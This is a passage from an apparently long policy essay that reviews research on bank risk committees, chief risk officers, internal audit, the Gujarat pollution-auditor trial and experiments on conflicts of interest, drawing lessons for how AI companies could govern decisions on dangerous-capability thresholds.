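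The theory makes it harder to count any result as evidence against committees, because risk could rise, fall or stay the same under a good one. It also allows for committees that do harm, since directors outside the committee may pay less attention to risk, and small groups of directors may keep information from the rest. Today's General Counsel's *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023) reports a similar worry about Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which all had separate risk committees when they collapsed. Those three failures are weak evidence about committees in general. More than 90% of large American banks had had a risk committee since 2014, so most banks that failed would have had one however well committees worked.

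In 2017, Stulz and colleagues interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. Every chair who answered the question said that the chief risk officer was their main contact at the company, and none described a chief executive who obstructed their dealings with risk staff. Stulz and colleagues conclude that these committees gather information for themselves and don't just approve whatever managers propose.

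The chairs were describing their own work, and those who run weak committees may have been less willing to talk for two hours. When asked how often they disagreed with managers about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That could mean managers brought them good policies, or that the chairs seldom challenged weak ones. Relying mainly on the risk officer is also risky, because that person can be wrong, as Wells Fargo's was about sales practices.

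The committees spent an average of 54% of their meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. Stulz and colleagues also had two language models classify the transcripts from the 14 banks. Where a transcript gave clear evidence on whether the committee had enough time for new issues, one model's classification was "enough" in 38% of cases and the other's in 75%. A committee with a full agenda of required tasks may have little time for a danger that no regulator has asked about.

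### How strong the risk staff are

Some researchers have looked at how much power the risk staff have as well as whether they exist. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts into an index for each year from 1994 to 2009:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
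- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the committee responsible for risk had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the method. The average fall on those days would be about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of 4.7%, a useful but not dramatic improvement.

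Banks that scored high on the index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. At first they seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more fully for bank size.

A cautious bank might choose both low risk and strong controls, which would make controls look more effective than they are. A bank that planned to take large risks might build strong controls to manage them, which would make controls look less effective. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that suffered badly did not strengthen their controls more than others did, which suggests that banks have lasting habits and do not simply adjust their controls to their risks.

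Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of such habits, and the result held. The comparison does not remove the effect of changes in attitude. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for whether a bank had changed its chief executive, but not for what kind of person took over, which Bushman and colleagues found matters for controls.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to isolate the part of a bank's index that came from outside influences, by predicting it from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. The result again held. But banks of similar size may also have entered the same new businesses or faced the same pressure from regulators, and either could have affected their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that separating the effect of controls from a change in a bank's appetite for risk is very difficult.

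Their finding does not necessarily contradict the studies of the Dodd-Frank Act. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer, partly because they defined the role broadly, so the differences by then were in status and activity. A bank can appoint an officer to comply with a law and still pay that person little and keep them out of senior meetings.

However, when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the quality of board oversight was significantly linked to tail risk on its own. An AI company therefore could not treat the index as a list of measures to adopt. Raising a risk officer's pay, for example, may do nothing if high pay is only a sign of the respect that reduces risk.

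### Whom the risk officer reports to

If the risk officer reports to the chief executive, the person with the most reason to want growth controls what the board hears. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether this mattered by comparing how American banks were organised in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

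The basic data covered 372 banks. Neither a risk committee nor a risk officer on the executive board made a significant difference to returns. For 85 mostly larger banks, the data also included whether the risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. Compared with banks that had neither arrangement on record, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, after adjusting for other differences.

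These are very large differences for a reporting line to make, since the average bank among the 85 lost about 26% of its value. But only seven of the banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One bank doing 70 points better for an unrelated reason would have raised the first group's average by 10 points. The banks also chose their own reporting lines, and a board that asked for a direct line may have been more careful in other ways. Aebi and colleagues had no outside event, such as a new law, that would let them separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of a more careful board.

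A risk committee that rarely met may have been worse than none. Among the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with lower returns, but each additional meeting per year was associated with higher returns. By these estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year before a bank with one had higher returns than a bank without one. The average was about four. Banks that expected trouble may have held more meetings, so these results don't show that adding meetings would raise returns.

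The results are consistent with the argument that risk officers should report directly to the board, but they are too fragile to show how much this helps. The Dodd-Frank Act required risk officers to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Schuett proposes the same arrangement for AI companies, but Aebi and colleagues did not test this dual reporting separately.

### What directors know

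The evidence from banks is mixed on whether boards that understand a danger oversee it better. Aebi and colleagues found that banks did worse in the crisis if more of their directors had been executives at banks or insurers. Among the 372 banks, returns were about 4 percentage points lower when the share of such directors was 10 percentage points higher. In the smaller samples, the gap ranged from about 1 to 10 points, depending on the banks and other factors included, and was often not statistically significant. They also cite a study by Minton and co-authors, who found that banks with more financial experts on the board took more risk, did better before the crisis and did worse during it.

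Stulz and colleagues found that at banks that had created a risk committee by choice, bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets if half the committee's members had risk expertise instead of none. That is a large difference, because bad loans averaged only 0.5% of assets in 2006 at banks with a committee. At banks that created a committee in 2010 or later, however, more expertise went with more loan losses.

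The study defined expertise loosely. It counted directors as risk experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had an MBA or a master's degree in finance. A similarly loose measure at an AI company might treat any director's computer science degree as evidence of expertise in biological weapons.

Expertise probably helps directors get more of whatever they want. Experts who want growth can find profitable risks that other directors would be afraid to take, and experts who want safety can notice a weak test. An AI company therefore has to consider its directors' goals as well as their knowledge.

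### Internal audit and misconduct

Research on internal auditors faces a further difficulty, because good auditors may both prevent misconduct and uncover it. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found that better internal audit, as professional standard-setters define it, goes with less misconduct by managers, including fraudulent accounts, bribery and misleading disclosures.

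This fits Schuett's case for internal audit at AI companies, but honest managers may also be more willing to pay for good auditors and let them work freely. The data also include only misconduct that somebody discovered, so a company looks worse if its auditors uncover a fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but clean if they quietly stop it early.

The evidence on misconduct applies more directly to concealed test results than to honest but biased judgments about what those results mean. Researchers who hope for a release can misread a test without lying to anyone, and an auditor who is good at detecting bribery may not notice the mistake.

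### What carries over to AI developers

The strongest lesson from the bank studies is that a new title or committee alone will probably do little for an AI company. A risk officer without access to the tests, or a committee that meets four times a year while new models appear more often, could satisfy a rule without changing any decision. AI companies have also made less progress in appointing risk officers than banks had by 1994. About 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer that year, but at least seven of the twelve AI safety frameworks scored in 2025 got no credit for having one.

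The theory of Stulz and colleagues also suggests that AI companies need somebody to check their measures of risk. Tests of dangerous capabilities are forward-looking, have no standard rulebook and depend heavily on the judgment of people who may want a release, much like the figures from a trading desk. A bank also has capital to absorb a mistake, but no company holds a reserve that could make up for a catastrophe.

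The theory's idea of a useful committee applies less well to AI companies. Stulz and colleagues assume that the committee serves shareholders, who would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous model. The outcomes in these studies are also mainly share prices, profits and loan losses, which would barely reflect a decision that endangered the public but not the company. However, OpenAI's board committee, unlike the bank committees in these studies, has a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit on safety questions.

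Supervisors inspected banks and rules required them to hold capital whether or not they had a risk committee, so adding one may have made little difference. AI developers have far fewer outside checks, so a committee with real power could matter more. But supervisors also read the minutes of bank committees and meet their chairs, which may help keep those committees active. An AI company's committee could become passive without any outsider noticing.

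Written limits are the closest thing in banking to capability thresholds. Many boards now adopt a risk appetite statement, which sets how much risk the bank should take. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies after regulators had intervened, found that those that adopted such practices performed significantly better, but the regulators may have demanded other improvements at the same time, which could explain the result. A bank can also usually measure its losses or lending more precisely than an AI company can measure a model's capabilities.

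Researchers could not simply repeat the bank studies on AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli could measure bad days in the stock market for 72 banks every year, but there are only about a dozen AI companies to compare, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a strong risk officer would halve it. If six of them had such an officer, there would be a 40% chance of no catastrophe at any of the 12 in ten years. If exactly one happened, the chance that it was at a company with an officer would be about one in three. A safeguard that halved the risk could therefore look useless, or even harmful, for a decade.

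Regulators could require companies above a certain size to have a risk officer, as the Dodd-Frank Act did, but too few AI companies would be near the threshold to compare those just above it with those just below. Studying decisions within companies would be more practical, because each model involves many tests and judgments. Companies could record how often a second team gets a different result, how many errors they find before release and how many after, how long a broken safeguard goes unnoticed, and how many days a tester's warning takes to reach the board.

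A company that looks harder for errors will find more of them, which biases these counts. Companies could reduce this bias by agreeing to recheck a fixed share of their tests, chosen at random and including tests with reassuring results. If the error rate in the rechecked tests fell after a company gave its risk team more independence, and did not fall at other companies over the same period, that would be more informative than waiting to see which company has a disaster.

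None of the bank studies tests whether a company decides better when one person judges the danger and another chooses the response, which is the arrangement that matters most for a threshold decision. The risk committees that Stulz and colleagues describe oversee policies and processes and leave management to the executives. They do not make findings about particular loans or trades that bind managers. The studies can therefore show only whether oversight is associated with better results.

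## Experiments on auditors and the people who pay them

Banks choose their own risk committees and reporting lines, so it is hard to tell whether these arrangements reduce risk or whether careful banks prefer them. Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning people to arrangements at random. In a large trial in India, auditors reported pollution much more honestly once the factories they checked no longer chose or paid them. Laboratory experiments are less encouraging. People who advised one side of a deal favoured that side even when they could earn money by being impartial, and internal auditors gave lower ratings of fraud risk when they reported to a board committee instead of to managers.

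### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

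Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their trial, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently skipped measurements and made up the results.

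The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system, which ran for two years from 2009 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
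- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the usual system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
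| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Unlike the auditors' readings, the repeat measurements did not cluster there, as they would have if factories had been saving money by cleaning their emissions just enough to comply. Under the usual system, 59% of the repeat measurements of airborne particles were over the limit, while auditors reported only 7% over it. A false reading just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract attention than one far below it.

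The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories that did not pay them, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the trial. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many readings just under the limit.

The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group contributed to that figure, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters.

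The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was over the limit but less than 1.5 times as high, and in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. More honest reports changed a factory's behaviour only if the factory expected a costly penalty. An AI company may get a similarly limited benefit from improving its determinations if executives can respond to them in ways that cost the company little.

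### Four changes at once

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could simply keep the extra money. Repeat measurements would not stop factories from looking for a lenient auditor if they could still choose their own. Randomly assigned auditors would still have a reason to skip the measurements if the fee were too low.

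There is some separate evidence on the bonus for accuracy. Reported pollution at the reformed factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the bonus began for every auditor in the reformed system at the same time, and something else that changed for them then might explain the jump.

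An AI company that adopts only one part of the reform therefore should not expect false reports to fall by 80%. METR and Transluce, for example, accept no payment for their work inside AI companies, but the companies still choose them. A public body could follow the reform more closely by assigning assessors at random from an approved list, paying them from a levy on all developers, and having another team rerun a fifth of their tests. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and learning how a developer works takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in such complicated settings an auditor might stay with a company for several years.

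The researchers estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### A legal limit and a capability threshold

Like a capability threshold, a pollution limit is set in advance and can be expensive to cross. The person who reports whether a factory or model has crossed the line may depend on the people who would bear the expense, and there is a temptation to report a result just below it.

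Regulators could look for the same pattern in AI. They would have reason for suspicion if models' reported scores often fell just short of the level suggesting that a model had crossed a danger threshold, while scores from independent reruns were more spread out. But each developer releases only a few major models a year, so a cluster could easily be due to chance.

The analogy is weaker for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles is a number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A test of an AI model is in one respect easier to repeat, because a saved copy of the model stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But repeating the test confirms only the score, and someone must still judge whether that score means the model has crossed the threshold.

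A company could copy only part of the trial. It could pay testers a bonus when independent reruns match their scores, and it could check their logs at random, though reruns would share any flaw in the test itself. It could not similarly reward the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous for being accurate, because it has no independent way to check whether they were right. If it rewarded them for agreeing with a second panel, they would have a reason to guess that panel's answer.

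### Honest people who take a side

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a measurement nobody had taken knew that the report was false, but many people who misjudge a model at an AI company will sincerely believe what they say. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied this kind of sincere error in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had hired them to examine the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. All 139 had recently moved to another large firm from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and their consent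 form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias", so they had reason to be careful.

A gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly. But the auditors had only imagined the client, and nobody's pay or job depended on their answers.

The second experiment produced a much larger effect. It put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The advisers first gave their clients advice that both sides could see. They were then told to estimate the company's value as impartially as possible, in private estimates that only the experimenters would read. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within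 $3 million of that.

The third experiment repeated this with another 112 people. In both experiments, the researchers asked the advisers how much their role had shifted their private estimates.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average private estimate by buyers' advisers | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Average private estimate by sellers' advisers | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
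| Gap between the two sides | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that the advisers thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The advisers knew they were biased but greatly underestimated the bias. They were also overconfident. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

In the second experiment, how the advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some could receive future business from the client. In the third, everyone received a flat fee, but some advisers never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. Those who never met their clients leaned $1.4 million towards the client's side, compared with $3.5 million for those who did, but there were too few people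 to tell whether this difference was real.

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In the same way, a researcher who has spent months preparing a model for launch may try hard to interpret a worrying result fairly and still lean towards release. Replacing company shares with a fixed salary, or requiring people to declare their conflicts of interest, might help less than expected, because people who know they are biased may still correct for only a small part of the bias.

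The 2010 experiments led Moore and colleagues to doubt that harsher legal penalties would do much either. People cannot fully correct a bias they do not notice, and a distant, uncertain punishment influences them less than a client they are dealing with now. The researchers conclude that removing the partisan role may be the only real remedy. This is a reason for an AI company to let someone who has never had the job of getting the model released decide whether it is too dangerous. It is also a reason not to give that decision to a team whose job is to argue that the model is dangerous, because the team will probably come to believe its own case too.

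The results also partly support hearing from both sides. The midpoint between the two groups of advisers was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, very close to the professors' $14 million. Someone who gave both groups equal weight would have done well, as the economic theory of opposed investigators suggests. But the errors cancelled out only because they were about the same size. At a company where most experts want a release, the average opinion will still lean towards it.

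### What a short task leaves out

The volunteers played an invented role for a few dollars. They couldn't be sued, fired or lose a professional reputation, risks that might have made them more careful. But employees at an AI company are much more attached to a model than a volunteer is to a stranger's imaginary business, which could make the bias worse. The experiments therefore show that a role can distort honest judgment, but not how much it would distort a real decision about whether a model is too dangerous.

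Another possible explanation is that the advisers gave their private estimates after their public advice and, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted the two to be consistent. A company could easily guard against this by having everyone who interprets the tests write down an estimate before any meeting about the launch. The written estimates would also help show later whether people had changed their minds because of new evidence or because of the discussion.

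The Gujarat reform changed more than how auditors were paid, which may explain why it made such a large difference when the type of pay made no clear difference in the laboratory. The reform also stopped factories from choosing their auditors and added checks, whereas every adviser in the laboratory still had a client, whatever the fee. Money and the risk of detection probably also affect deliberate falsification more than unnoticed bias.

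AI companies could have both problems. Rerunning randomly chosen tests would help against a tester who knowingly cuts elicitation short or leaves out a bad result. If a researcher reads an ambiguous result too generously, a rerun will produce the same ambiguous result, so the company needs a different person to interpret it.

### Reporting bad news to the board

The usual advice is that internal auditors should report to the board, because managers have reasons to suppress bad news. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested this advice on 172 experienced internal auditors. They asked the auditors to assess fraud risk, and varied both the level of risk and whether the assessment would go to management or to the board's audit committee.

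Auditors gave lower ratings of fraud risk when they reported to the committee than when they reported to management, although on the usual view they should have been at least as frank with the committee. Norman and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the auditors' feeling that reporting a high risk to the committee was more dangerous for them personally than reporting it to management.

The IIA's *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, which introduces the study to the institute's members, suggests that the threat might come from the audit committee itself, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the new stock exchange rules gave it substantial authority over internal audit. Auditors who take a suspicion to the directors may also embarrass managers they have to work with every day.

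The effect is better supported than this explanation, which depends partly on auditors' reports of their own feelings. A lower rating is also not always worse, because auditors may mention a vague suspicion to a manager who can look into it but want firmer evidence before they alarm the board. The directors would then get fewer false alarms but hear about real problems later. This would be a serious flaw at a company that follows the rule-out standard, because its directors need to know about doubts as well as proven dangers.

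The study also tested having auditors assess the components of fraud risk separately, which did not bring the expected benefits. An AI company might similarly divide a determination into smaller questions, such as whether a model could help a novice obtain materials or correct mistakes. That may make the reasoning clearer, but the company should not assume it will make frightened people more candid.

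### How realistic the fear is

Internal auditors often face pressure. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) describes a survey of 494 heads of internal audit in North America. More than half said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Some were threatened with dismissal, and others had their budgets cut.

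The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) reports that directors on audit committees found an allegation less credible when it threatened their own reputations, which gave them a justification for not investigating it. A director who has publicly defended an AI company's safety record might react the same way to evidence that an earlier model had crossed a threshold unnoticed. An auditor who expects this reaction may soften the report.

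### Later experiments on reporting lines

Related studies have produced mixed results. In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (2018), Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 internal auditors from the gambling industry a case in which managers and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. They varied whom the auditors reported to and whether the company used internal audit to train future managers.

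If it did not, the reporting line made no significant difference to the auditors' risk assessments. If it did, auditors who reported to senior managers gave risk assessments closer to what those managers wanted. This supports the usual advice, at least for auditors who hope for promotion. But the auditors' overall recommendations were unexpectedly more favourable to the investment when they went to the audit committee, even though the managers were the ones who favoured investing.

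Hoos and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Rose, Rose and Norman in which auditors who expected to become senior managers were less objective. Giving the board more power over their promotion reduced their objectivity further. Moving control of an auditor's career from the chief executive to the directors may therefore just change whom the auditor tries to please.

*The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) found no significant difference between how future managers and career auditors rated fraud and control risks. Whether they reported to the finance chief or to the chair of the audit committee made no significant difference to this comparison. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) studied 117 certified internal auditors and found that their involvement in managing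 the risks affected their willingness to report to the audit committee, but a strong relationship with the committee did not.

These experiments used different tasks and different pairs of superiors, so none of them directly confirms or refutes the 2010 result. Together they suggest that a reporting line has no fixed effect, and that auditors respond to what each superior wants and can do to them. Wells Fargo's auditors reported directly to a board committee and still left out the most important information.

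An AI company could make it less personally risky for auditors to report candidly. It should not do this by having them report only to managers, who could then bury the findings. Sending reports automatically to both managers and directors would protect auditors, as it would a chief risk officer. The company could also bar auditors from moving into research or product jobs for a few years, and have someone who doesn't receive an auditor's reports decide that auditor's pay.

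### An experiment on assessors of AI models

A developer could test these effects when it asks experts to judge past models again with the models' names hidden. It would tell a random half of the experts that they were advising the launch team and the other half that they were advising a board committee. In a second round, all the experts would advise the same body, but half would expect the chief executive to read their findings and half would expect the directors to read them.

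Somebody outside the company should design the study and decide beforehand what result would lead to a change in the rules. Research at Carnegie Mellon University found that physicians and financial planners showed a motivated bias when judging conflict-of-interest rules for their own profession. AI executives may likewise persuade themselves to reject a rule that would take a decision away from them.

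A company could probably run this test even with few experts. If advising the launch team distorted judgment as much as advising a buyer or seller did in the second experiment, about a dozen assessors in each group could probably detect it. To detect a difference as small as the one among the professional auditors (21% versus 29%), the company would need about 450 independent judgments from each group, so each assessor would have to judge many old cases.
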